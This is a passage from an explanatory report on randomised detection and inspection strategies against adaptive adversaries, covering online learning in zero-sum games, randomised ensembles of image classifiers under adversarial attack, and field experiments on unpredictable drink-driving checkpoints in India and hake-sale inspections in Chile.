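In step 3, the defender must find out whether each detector would have been right, including those that weren't drawn. To do this, the defender needs the item's true label and must run every detector on the item, although the detectors that weren't drawn can be run after the decision.

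Often the defender learns only whether the detector it used was right, which is called bandit feedback. It then usually estimates each detector's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of having drawn that detector, and counting zero for the others. These estimates are right on average but much noisier. A standard regret bound becomes √(2TN ln N), which is 52.7 in the example, so the guarantee after 1,000 rounds falls to just under 60%.

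Missed manipulations that nobody ever discovers cause a more serious problem. If the only errors on record are false alarms, reported by people whose genuine items were flagged, the weights move towards whichever detector flags the least. A detector that calls everything genuine would have a perfect record. The regret bound would still hold for recorded errors, but it would imply nothing about accuracy.

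One remedy is to investigate a random share r of all items thoroughly, including those that passed, and count each error found as 1/r errors. The regret is then at most √(2T ln N / r). With 10% of items investigated, the bound is 118 over 1,000 rounds, which guarantees an accuracy of only 53%. Over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee rises to 61%. If investigation can't show whether an item was manipulated, no learning rule can help, because the defender's records look the same whether a detector misses every manipulated item or none. The defender must then calculate the mix from tests on manipulated items whose origin is known.

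### Average play and day-to-day play

The guarantees above concern averages over many rounds. They don't imply that the current mix is close to an equilibrium, and it usually isn't if both sides use standard learning rules.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights, with players who adjust continuously. If the game has an equilibrium in which both sides use every choice with positive probability, the players' mixes cycle. From almost any starting point, they return arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. In the detection example, when the defender favours A, the attacker shifts towards method 2. B then becomes more attractive to the defender, and as the defender shifts towards B, the attacker moves back to method 1. Regret per round shrinks quickly even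 while the mixes cycle, so low regret does not show that play has settled.

When the players adjust in separate steps, each reacts to the other's previous strategy and overshoots. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that the players' strategies then move away from a fully mixed equilibrium, towards the boundary where some choices have almost no probability. They argue that this happens even if the steps get smaller over time. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), when the players learn from sampled choices, their behaviour concentrates around pure strategies, the opposite of what the equilibrium of matching pennies predicts.

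This matters to a defender when some items are worth more than others. Suppose the attacker uses method 1 on 100 worthless items. B will typically have made 40 more errors than A, so the defender draws A with probability 95%. If the attacker then uses method 2 on a valuable item, the defender's accuracy on it is 42%. The defender's average accuracy over all rounds is still good because it did well on the worthless items. The bound would cover this case if the defender could weight each loss by the item's importance, but the defender may not know what an item is worth to the attacker.

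A defender who searches for a mix by simulating both sides should deploy the average of all the mixes in the simulation, because the last one may be far from the equilibrium.

### Rules whose latest mix converges

A small change to multiplicative weights can make the current mix converge as well. In the optimistic version, the defender multiplies each weight by

e^(−η(2ℓᵢ(t) − ℓᵢ(t−1)))

where ℓᵢ(t) is the loss in the latest round and ℓᵢ(t−1) the loss in the round before. Counting the latest loss twice amounts to a forecast that the next round will resemble it, and subtracting the older loss removes the previous forecast. This dampens the overshooting. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the mixes converge to the equilibrium if it is unique, which is true of almost all zero-sum games.

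The result assumes that both players use the optimistic rule and see their expected losses against the opponent's full mixed strategy. A real attacker has no reason to follow the rule, so the result is more useful for simulation than as a guarantee for deployed detectors.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, traced this to equilibria in which some choice has a small probability δ. The distance to equilibrium after T rounds shrinks roughly like e^(−cT), where c is about e^(−1/δ). In the 65% example, δ is 0.375 and c is about 0.07. In the transparency study's game between defended and undefended image models, the attacker's equilibrium used an undefended surrogate only 5.28% of the time, so c would be about 6 × 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants that depend on the game. Lazarsfeld and colleagues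 also showed that in games with two choices per side, at least one of the mixes in the first T rounds comes within about T^(−1/2) of being unexploitable, however small δ is. In a simulation, the defender can easily find that round by computing the worst case of every mix.

Another approach is for each player to play the running average of the mixes that an ordinary learning rule recommends. Because payoffs are linear in the mixes, each player can use successive averages to work out the mix most recently recommended to the other, and feed that to the learning rule. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) develops this idea and extends it to bandit feedback, where the players must first estimate the payoffs they don't observe.

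Under bandit feedback, however, the current mix converges much more slowly. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) reviews the known rates. Average play can approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2), but if the players can't coordinate or communicate, their current mixes can approach it only at t^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, getting within one percentage point takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate and 100 million at the second.

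### Outside zero-sum games

When the game isn't zero-sum, low regret on both sides leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over pairs of choices in which neither player would gain by switching in advance to one fixed choice. The choices can be correlated because both players react to the same history, so some pairs occur more often than they would if the players chose independently. In a zero-sum game, each player's overall frequencies in such a distribution form a Nash equilibrium, but in other games they may not. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example in which the players use only choices that are always worse than some alternative.

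Some learning rules also compare each choice with every possible replacement. These rules lead to a correlated equilibrium, a stricter condition in which a player who knows the choice the distribution has assigned to them still has no reason to switch.

Fictitious play can fail too. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave a non-zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play cycles for ever and the frequencies never settle. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits Koichi Miyasawa with a 1961 proof that fictitious play converges when each side has two choices, under a particular tie-breaking rule.

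Working through the inequalities shows that the one-period inspection game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. This is the Nash equilibrium, in which the defender checks 20% of the time and the attacker attacks 10% of the time, so two sides with low regret will approach those frequencies.

A learning defender in that game is also much safer than one who adopts the equilibrium mix from the start. The 20% mix loses 8.2 per round to someone who always attacks. A defender with low regret does nearly as well as the best fixed choice, and always checking loses only 1 per round. Losses in this game run up to 10, so the regret bound is ten times larger than before, or 186 over 1,000 rounds. The learning defender therefore loses at most 1.19 per round on average over those rounds, whatever the attacker does. This again assumes that the defender finds out about missed attacks.

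### When a new manipulation method appears

An equilibrium mix guarantees its accuracy only against the methods included in the game. Suppose the attacker discovers method 3, against which A is right 30% of the time and B 60%. The old mix is right only 49% of the time against this method. The best mix now uses A with probability 1/7, and the value of the game falls from 65% to 56%.

The regret bound still holds after the discovery because it doesn't depend on a list of methods. But it compares the defender with the best single detector over the whole period, so regret can be low even if the defender's accuracy is poor for a long stretch. Suppose the attacker uses method 1 for the first 500 rounds and method 3 for the next 500. After the first half, B has made about 200 more errors than A, and its weight is less than a millionth of A's. B then makes only 0.3 fewer errors per round than A,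 so it would need 667 rounds to catch up. The defender still uses A 98% of the time in the last round, and is right about 30% of the time throughout the second half, when B would have been right 60% of the time. Regret remains low because the defender's average accuracy over the 1,000 rounds is about 60%, the same as A's, and B's would have been only 55%.

A defender can recover faster by keeping every detector's probability at or above some minimum. With a minimum of 0.5%, B would overtake A about 240 rounds after method 3 appeared, but the defender loses a little accuracy in quiet periods. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi treat this as the problem of tracking the best expert, where the defender is compared with a sequence of detectors that may change over time.

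Convergence of the current mix is less reliable when the game changes. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) compares optimistic rules with extra-gradient rules, in which a player makes a trial move and observes the response before making the real one. Both converge when payoffs are fixed, but they behave differently from each other when payoffs change periodically.

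### Retraining on the latest attack

Many defenders respond to a new attack by replacing their detector with one retrained on that attack. This is a best reply to the most recent round, and how well it works depends on which side adapts faster. In the 65% example, a defender who retrains against method 2 switches from A to B. The attacker then switches to method 1, the defender returns to A, and the attacker returns to method 2.

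| Who adapts first | Accuracy in successive rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker, before each retraining | 40%, 50%, 40%, 50% | 45% |
| Both at the same time | 90%, 40%, 80%, 50% | 65% |
| The defender, before each new attack | 90%, 80%, 90%, 80% | 85% |

A defender who is reliably faster than the attacker should keep retraining, since 85% is far above the value of the game. But an attacker who can test a detector as soon as it is released will usually be faster, and then the defender would do better to leave B in place permanently.

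Retraining on all past attacks, in proportion to how often each occurred, is a form of fictitious play. Each new detector is a best reply to the attacker's whole history, but it is still a single fixed detector with its own weaknesses. The defender can instead keep the earlier versions and pick one at random each time, using multiplicative weights to set the probabilities. Keeping many versions adds little regret, because the bound grows only with the square root of ln N, where N is the number of versions. Storage and computation may matter more, because the defender must run every version on each item to update the weights.

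## Have randomised classifiers held up in experiments?

The large gains that researchers first reported for randomised classifiers disappeared under stronger attacks. Later randomised classifiers have held up better, but their gains are smaller. In a 2023 comparison, drawing at random from four or five image classifiers raised accuracy under attack by about three to five percentage points over a single classifier. Running four classifiers on every image and combining their outputs did about as well as the random draw, but took four times as much computation.

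Unless stated otherwise, the attacker in these experiments treats each item separately, knows every classifier and its probability, and gets one attempt without seeing which classifier was drawn. Most of the tests use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The classifier has to name the category of an altered photograph, not detect the alteration, so the tests are only indirect evidence about detectors of manipulation. The theorem that some deterministic rule can match any mix of classifiers doesn't apply here, because there are ten labels.

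### The first results

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* mixes two neural networks using a procedure called boosted adversarial training. The first network goes through ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on images altered to fool the first. In the published results, the defender randomly picks the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%.

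The main test used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases a classifier's loss and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the permitted change. Each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A second attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, instead limited the total distance between the original and altered images.

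| Classifier | Unaltered images | PGD | Total distance up to 0.4 | Up to 0.6 | Up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 42% | 60% | 47% | 35% |
| Mix of two | 80% | 55% | 60% | 57% | 53% |

The baseline was a single adversarially trained classifier, the same kind as the mix's first member. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the mix scored 40% under PGD and the single classifier scored 26%.

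The researchers took the usual precautions of attacking the mix as a whole, using its exact probabilities, and running the attack for 100 steps, five times as many as in training. They warned that the results were not a guarantee, since better attacks might follow.

Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller gain in 2021. They trained mixes of up to four networks, all using a standard design called ResNet-18. In most training steps, they picked one network at random and trained it on images altered to fool the current mix. In the others, they adjusted the probability of using each network. The mixes beat a single adversarially trained network by a little more than 1% under attack, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Compared with a single network, training took about four times as long for a mix of two and twelve times as long for a mix of four. They kept the better of two runs for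 each mix and acknowledged that the experiments took too much computation to support precise conclusions.

One of their additional tests shows that relying on a weaker attack can lead a defender to pick the worse version of a classifier. They saved a mix of five networks at various points in training and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD. The version from near the end of training did best. But under a stronger attack with 100 steps, that version scored 45.3%, while one from about halfway through training scored 47.6%.

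### Why the usual attack misses

Both studies attacked the mix by increasing the average loss of its members. Loss is a smooth measure of how wrong a classifier's output is. Attackers use it because the error count doesn't change until an item crosses a decision boundary, so they can't tell from the count which way to alter the item. For a mix, though, the alteration with the highest average loss may not be the one that causes the most errors.

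Suppose an item lies 0.8 units from detector A's boundary and 0.8 from detector B's, the two boundaries are at right angles, and the attacker can move the item by 1. Moving straight towards A's boundary crosses it, so an equal mix is wrong half the time. Moving diagonally towards both boundaries covers only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither detector. A common choice of loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the distance still to go before the boundary and is negative once the item has crossed it. The average losses are then

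straight at A: ½ × [log(1 + e^0.2) + log(1 + e^(−0.8))] ≈ 0.58
diagonal: log(1 + e^(−0.09)) ≈ 0.65

The attack therefore moves the item diagonally and fails. An evaluator would record 100% accuracy on this item, when the true accuracy is 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that the problem is general for classifiers with two labels and linear boundaries. Each step of an attack on the average loss is equivalent to a step against a blend of the members, which may not be in the mix. If the members' gradients cancel out, the attack stops moving. Researchers train networks to have different gradients, hoping to give them separate weaknesses, but this can therefore raise a mix's measured accuracy without making it more robust.

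A more thorough search doesn't fix this. Against one mix of classifiers, the average-loss attack reduced accuracy to 61.1%. Restarting the attack ten times from random positions, which normally strengthens it, reduced accuracy only to 63.0%. The restarts found alterations with a higher average loss, but those alterations caused slightly fewer errors.

Even with the right objective, attacking a mix is hard because the attacker has to decide which members to fool together. Meunier and colleagues point out that, for detectors with straight boundaries, finding an alteration that fools as many as possible is equivalent to finding a linear classifier with the fewest errors, which is NP-hard. Detectors that add fresh random noise to each item are also hard to attack, because the evaluator has to estimate their average behaviour from a sample of draws, and a small sample can mislead the attack. In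 all these cases, an attack that misses the worst alteration makes the defence look better than it is.

### How the gains disappeared

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack specifically for mixes, called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers). It goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each member, it finds the shortest way across its boundary and adjusts the current alteration to cross it. It keeps the adjustment only if the mix's expected accuracy doesn't rise. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so ARC treats each boundary as straight near the item and repeats the process in small steps.

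In the example above, ARC would move the item straight across one of the boundaries, and that detector would mislabel it. For two-label classifiers with straight boundaries, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC finds an alteration that lowers the mix's accuracy whenever every member labels the item correctly and some permitted alteration fools at least one of them. The alteration it finds may not be the most damaging one, and the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

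They then rebuilt the 2020 defence with several network designs and image datasets. The table shows accuracy under attacks that can change each colour value by only a limited amount.

| Images and network | Single adversarially trained network | Mix, average-loss attack | Mix, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
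| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-20 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The mix looked 9 to 15 points better than the single network under the average-loss attack, but it was 1.5 to 6 points worse in every case under ARC.

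The single network in each row is also the first and stronger member of the mix, so the table compares each mix with its best member. The table uses PGD to attack the single network and ARC to attack the mix, which could have favoured the single network. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also used ARC while varying the probabilities, and accuracy was always highest when the defender used the first network every time.

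The ResNet-20 mix's accuracy under ARC was 40.7%, close to what we would expect if the second network contributed nothing. The defender drew the first network about 90% of the time, and that network classified 45.7% of images correctly under attack. If the attacker could always fool the second network, the mix's accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.7% ≈ 41.1%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses, using a method called DVERGE. Each network correctly classified about 87% of images altered to fool one of the others, but its accuracy fell to zero under attacks aimed directly at it. An equal mix of the three scored 43.4% under the average-loss attack, about the same as an adversarially trained network, but only 14.9% under ARC, which could often find a single alteration that fooled several of the networks at once.

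### Fitting the probabilities

The failure of the 2020 defence left open whether a better-constructed mix of classifiers could work. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag published one method for choosing the probabilities in a mix and another for training its classifiers.

The first relies on how adversarial risk changes with the probabilities qᵢ. If the attack stays fixed and fools member i on a share gᵢ of the items, the mix's risk is Σᵢ qᵢgᵢ, so gᵢ is the rate at which the risk rises with qᵢ. When the probabilities change enough, the attacker switches to a different attack, which creates a corner in the graph of the risk. The shares gᵢ still form a subgradient, a slope that remains usable at corners. The graph is also convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum.

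The optimal sampling algorithm has these steps:

1. Start with equal probabilities.
2. Attack the current mix on every training item and record each member's error rate gᵢ.
3. Subtract a small multiple of gᵢ from each qᵢ.
4. Project the result back onto the probabilities, meaning replace it with the nearest set of non-negative numbers that add up to one.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller steps, and keep the best mix found.

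For example, suppose an attack on an equal mix of A and B fools A on 60% of items and B on 30%. Subtracting 0.1 times these rates from the starting probabilities of 0.5 gives 0.44 for A and 0.47 for B. Adding 0.045 to each brings the total back to one, so the next mix uses A 48.5% of the time and B 51.5%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the result approaches the best mix if every attack finds the worst alteration, but their proof doesn't rule out very slow progress. With five members and the most favourable first step, their bound still allows an error of about 26 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. Meunier and colleagues use nearly the same procedure but keep the step size fixed, and their bound in this case is about 4.5 points. Both are worst-case bounds, and the actual error may be much smaller. For two or three members, Dbouk and Shanbhag skip the search and compare the few candidate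 mixes directly.

### Training members to work together

The training method, BARRE (Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles), adds one network at a time. The first goes through ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on images altered to fool the whole current mix, including the new network. The algorithm periodically recalculates the probability of choosing each network.

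This corrects the main fault of the 2020 method, whose second network never trained on attacks aimed at itself. As a safeguard, the mix includes an ordinary adversarially trained network, and the sampling algorithm can give that network all the probability if the others don't help. The safeguard could fail if the attack is too weak to show that one of the other networks is harmful.

The 2023 experiments used an improved version of ARC and compared BARRE with two simpler ways of making a mix. One was to train several networks independently from different random starting points. The other was to draw at random from networks trained by MRBoost, a method designed for deterministic ensembles. All the mixes shared the same first network, which is also the single network in the table. The ResNet-18 mixes had four networks and the others had five.

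| Images and network | Single network | Independently trained mix | MRBoost mix | BARRE mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.04% | 21.11% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 25.95% | 27.53% |
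| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 25.65% | 26.93% |

Every mix beat the single network, which was a member of the mix and, according to Dbouk and Shanbhag, typically the strongest. BARRE's gains in robust accuracy range from 2.8 to 5.4 points, and it was also more accurate than the single network on unaltered images.

Most of this gain didn't require special training. Independently trained networks supplied 3.8 of the 5.4 points with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 2.7 of the 3.4 points with ResNet-18. These networks aren't deliberately made diverse, but they are all about equally robust, unlike those trained with the 2020 method.

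The MRBoost networks show why a defender should calculate the probabilities instead of drawing every network equally often. In the MobileNetV1 mix on CIFAR-10, the algorithm gave four of the five networks a probability of 25% each and never used the fifth. Drawing all five equally would have lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 48.1%.

### Drawing one network or running them all

Dbouk and Shanbhag also compared BARRE with MRBoost in its intended form, a deterministic ensemble that runs every network and adds their scores. The results on CIFAR-10 with four networks were as follows.

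| Network and method | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, random draw | 46.44% | 75.95% | 81 million |
| ResNet-20, all four | 46.34% | 76.96% | 324 million |
| MobileNetV1, random draw | 49.38% | 79.54% | 312 million |
| MobileNetV1, all four | 49.36% | 80.14% | 1.2 billion |
| ResNet-18, random draw | 52.13% | 83.54% | 1.1 billion |
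| ResNet-18, all four | 52.15% | 85.07% | 4.4 billion |

Accuracy under attack is practically the same for both methods. The deterministic ensemble is 0.6 to 1.5 points better on unaltered images, while the random draw needs a quarter of the computation. Both have to keep four networks in memory.

This table compares two training methods as well as two ways of using the networks. The ResNet-18 results allow a cleaner comparison, because Dbouk and Shanbhag used the same four MRBoost networks both ways. Adding up the networks' scores gave 52.15% accuracy under attack, and drawing one network at random gave 51.82%. Randomness therefore gave no accuracy advantage over running the same networks together, but it took less computation.

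A defender with more computation could also use one larger network. A single MobileNetV1 needs 312 million operations, about as many as four ResNet-20 networks run together. Its accuracy was 46.22% under attack and 79.01% on unaltered images, compared with 46.34% and 76.96% for the four smaller networks. Picking one of the four ResNet-20 networks at random matched both under attack with only 81 million operations. The case for the mix is therefore strongest where computation is scarce but there is enough memory to store all four networks.

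### How far the mixes are from the limit

The lower bound on the risk of a mix of five classifiers is a fifth of its strongest member's risk. The single ResNet-20 had a risk of 58.01% on CIFAR-10. If no other member was stronger, the mix's risk was at least 11.6%, which would allow an accuracy of up to 88.4%. BARRE's accuracy was 47.35%.

In practice the ceiling is lower because the attacker can always leave an image unaltered. The mix classified only 76.28% of unaltered images correctly, so its accuracy under attack can't exceed that figure. Even so, the single network was 34 points below this ceiling, and the mix gained only 5.4 of those points. The second network added 2.4 points, and each later one added about 1.

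Dbouk and Shanbhag interpret the gap as room for improvement. That may be too hopeful, because the bound takes the members' risks as given and assumes that almost no alteration fools two of them. It doesn't show that anyone can train five equally strong networks whose weaknesses overlap so little.

The accuracy figures may be too high. ARC has no guarantee for neural networks, and a mix is harder to attack well than a single network, so any weakness in the attack probably makes the mix look more accurate than it is. The 2023 results are still more credible than the 2020 ones, because the researchers tested their own defence with the attack that had broken its predecessor.

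### Letting both sides randomise in training

In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to compute a mixed equilibrium directly. Earlier methods either allowed only certain kinds of mix or assumed a fixed list of classifiers. Their algorithm, Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), adjusts the networks and their probabilities together against a simulated attacker that also randomises.

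In each round, the simulated attacker draws an altered version of every training image at random, with a preference for damaging ones. The probability of an alteration is proportional to

e^(average loss / β)

where a smaller β concentrates the attack on the worst alterations. FRAT approximates this draw by adding random noise to the steps of PGD, so an attack takes about as much computation as usual. Each network then takes a training step on the altered images, and the algorithm updates its probability by multiplicative weights, as in a repeated game, except that the networks themselves also change between rounds.

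Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the algorithm, which changes continuously instead of in steps, approaches a mixed equilibrium. Under mild assumptions and with a suitable β, its distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the training time. The practical algorithm uses a limited number of networks and updates them in steps, so it only approximates the version in the proof.

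The FRAT paper compares its algorithm with existing ones on artificial data, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and concludes that it is efficient. But FRAT's attacker follows the average loss, and attacks that did the same made the 2020 defence look stronger than it was. An equilibrium for average loss need not be one for the error rate, so an algorithm can approach the first without achieving good worst-case accuracy. The paper also describes the 2020 defence as a significant improvement on adversarial training, although Dbouk and Shanbhag had shown the opposite about a year earlier.

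### Several kinds of manipulation at once

Each experiment so far has used one kind of alteration, but many defenders face several. A mix of detectors might help more there, since one detector can catch alterations that another misses.

The 2020 paper came close to testing this. It trained its networks against alterations with a limit on each colour value, then used the Carlini–Wagner attack to test them against alterations with a limit on total distance. The mix had its largest advantage, 18 points, at the largest distance limit. However, the attack searched for an alteration of any size and counted as a failure if the one it found exceeded the limit, so it could miss a smaller alteration that would have worked.

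When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained networks for the total-distance limit, the mixes again did worse than the single network under ARC. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the single network scored 62.4%. The mix appeared to score 69.2%, but only 55.4% under ARC. Each test used the same limit in training and in the attack, so an attacker who could choose between the two kinds of alteration for each image might do more damage.

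In Fenaux and colleagues' transparency study, where the attacker could choose among nine attacks, mixing gained almost nothing over always using a defended model.

Some evidence suggests that different text classifiers share many weaknesses. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers altered texts to fool one neural network. The altered texts always fooled that network, and they fooled two networks of different designs 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. If all three rates apply to the same texts, a detector that picked one of the three networks at random, with equal probability, would be wrong on about 92% of them. A majority vote would be wrong on at least 90%, because the first network is always fooled and the attacker needs to fool only one more. An attacker who targeted all three networks from the start could do at least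 as well.

Machine-written text may be a more promising case, since Shill and Nandi found no single alteration that weakened all nine detectors they tested. If an attacker had to pick one of those alterations, a defender could gain from randomising among the detectors. The gain would shrink if the attacker could choose a different alteration for each text, or combine several in the same text.

Deterministic combinations have also done well in recent tests. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which compared defences for network intrusion detectors, the most robust was an adversarially trained ensemble that combines many models by fixed rules. The attackers developed their attacks on other models, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who knows the ensemble. It also doesn't establish whether picking one of the ensemble's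 models at random would have done better or worse. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues' 2026 defence picks ensemble members at random, but they judge it by the number of queries an attacker needs, not by worst-case accuracy.

A defender choosing among detectors of malware or synthetic images can calculate a mix by testing each detector against each known method and solving the linear program. To learn whether the mix is worthwhile, the defender would have to compare it with the best single detector and with a vote among the same detectors. The comparison would also need to include a method left out of the calculation, because the guarantee covers only the methods used in it.

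## Does unpredictable inspection work against people who adapt?

In two field experiments, one on drink-driving in India and one on illegal fish sales in Chile, inspections that moved around unpredictably reduced offending more than inspections on a fixed pattern. Offenders had weeks to learn the pattern in both experiments. But the unpredictable inspections also reached more places, so unpredictability may not explain the whole difference.

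In both experiments, offenders could observe past inspections but didn't know where the next one would be. As in the inspection game, they could also choose not to offend.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with the police of Rajasthan, an Indian state where officers had almost never tested drivers for alcohol. The experiment covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. The researchers randomly assigned 75 to fixed checkpoints, 72 to rotating checkpoints and 76 to a control group with no new checkpoints.

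Before the assignment, local police chiefs ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Stations with fixed checkpoints always used the top-ranked place, on the weekday the chief thought best. Stations with rotating checkpoints moved among all three places on random days, following a schedule the researchers drew up. Both groups held one to three checkpoints a week, from 7pm to 10pm, for one to three months.

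The table shows how night-time accidents and deaths changed relative to the control group, during the crackdown and the 90 days after it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Checkpoints | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −8% (−31% to +15%) | −22% (−55% to +11%) |
| Rotating | −35% (−58% to −13%) | −36% (−75% to +4%) |

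The difference between fixed and rotating checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths (p = 0.49). The paper's abstract attributes reductions of 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints, but according to the main text these are averages for all stations with checkpoints.

Drivers appear to have learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. The police caught an average of 1.26 drunk drivers per checkpoint across both groups. With each week of the crackdown, the number caught per checkpoint fell by about 0.10 at fixed checkpoints but only 0.01 at rotating ones. Accidents around fixed checkpoints didn't fall detectably, as they would have if people had stopped drinking and driving. Banerjee and colleagues therefore conclude that drivers were taking other roads.

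After the crackdown, the researchers asked every station to hold one more checkpoint, at the second-ranked place. Stations that had rotated caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than control stations. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer, although they had never checked that road before. The 32% figure is too imprecise to rule out no effect, but it fits a learning model the researchers estimated from the data. In the model, drivers who meet the police on the first road infer that the second is risky too, but they soon return to the third, where they least expect a checkpoint.

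The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unpredictability, because the rotating checkpoints covered three roads and the fixed ones covered only one. Rotating checkpoints on a published timetable would have separated the effect of unpredictability from the effect of covering more roads, but no station did this. Banerjee registered the trial in 2017, nearly six years after the checkpoints ended, so the registration isn't evidence of which analyses the researchers had planned in advance.

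### The best mix depends on what drivers believe

Banerjee and colleagues used their model to find the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints over 120 days. They varied drivers' initial beliefs and whether the police announced the campaign.

| Drivers' beliefs about the campaign | Announced? | Best duration | Share on top-ranked road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
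| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct on average | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct on average | Yes | Over 22 days | 5–95% | 100% |

In Rajasthan, drivers didn't expect checkpoints on the less popular roads, so the police had to hold some there to convince them otherwise. Drivers who already know the police's usual strategy need to learn only that a campaign has begun, and they learn this fastest if the police put most checkpoints on the road with the most drunk driving. Even then, the police do best to hold 10% of checkpoints elsewhere, because otherwise drivers would know that the other roads were safe and switch to them.

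These results come from simulations, and the model's parameters are estimated imprecisely. For example, the estimated cost to a driver of meeting a checkpoint has a standard error almost as large as the estimate. Still, the results suggest that an even rotation may not be the best policy everywhere.

### Illegal fish sales in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service to vary how inspectors enforced the ban in 2015. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

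The vendors work in groups called circuits, which move together between street markets on set days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to receive inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of these on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekday each week, and 44 on days that varied unpredictably. Separately, the researchers assigned 49 of the 83 circuits to one visit a week and 34 to two.

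Trained shoppers measured illegal sales by posing as customers and trying to buy hake, even when none was on display. Over the month, the share of stalls selling hake fell by 36 percentage points in circuits without inspections or a separate publicity campaign. The table shows the additional change in circuits with inspections, with 95% confidence intervals again calculated from the standard errors.

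| Inspection schedule | Additional change in stalls selling hake (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Predictable | −6 (−22 to +10) |
| Unpredictable | −19 (−38 to −1) |
| Once a week | −16 (−34 to +1) |
| Twice a week | −7 (−26 to +12) |

Unpredictable inspections reduced sales significantly more than predictable ones (p = 0.036), though the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak held the number of visits per week constant in this comparison, so extra inspections can't explain the result. But unpredictable inspections may have worked partly by reaching more markets, because an inspector who always comes on the same weekday always finds the circuit at the same market.

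Vendors took advantage of this in the second half of the month, when they were more likely to sell hake at markets where they hadn't met an inspector than at those where they had. Vendors who had met inspectors on different weekdays and in different markets also reduced their sales by 9 points more than vendors who had met them only at one market on one weekday. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the fisheries service didn't choose at random which markets to visit within a circuit, and because the researchers hadn't specified their tests of learning in advance.

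Vendors also found ways to pass an inspection. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, before the ban, and inspectors tended to let them off. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were using one of these tricks. Vendors in control markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected circuit used neither.

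Two visits a week appeared to work less well than one, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). If it is real, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model may explain it, because vendors in the model expect more inspections after each visit but also learn what inspectors overlook.

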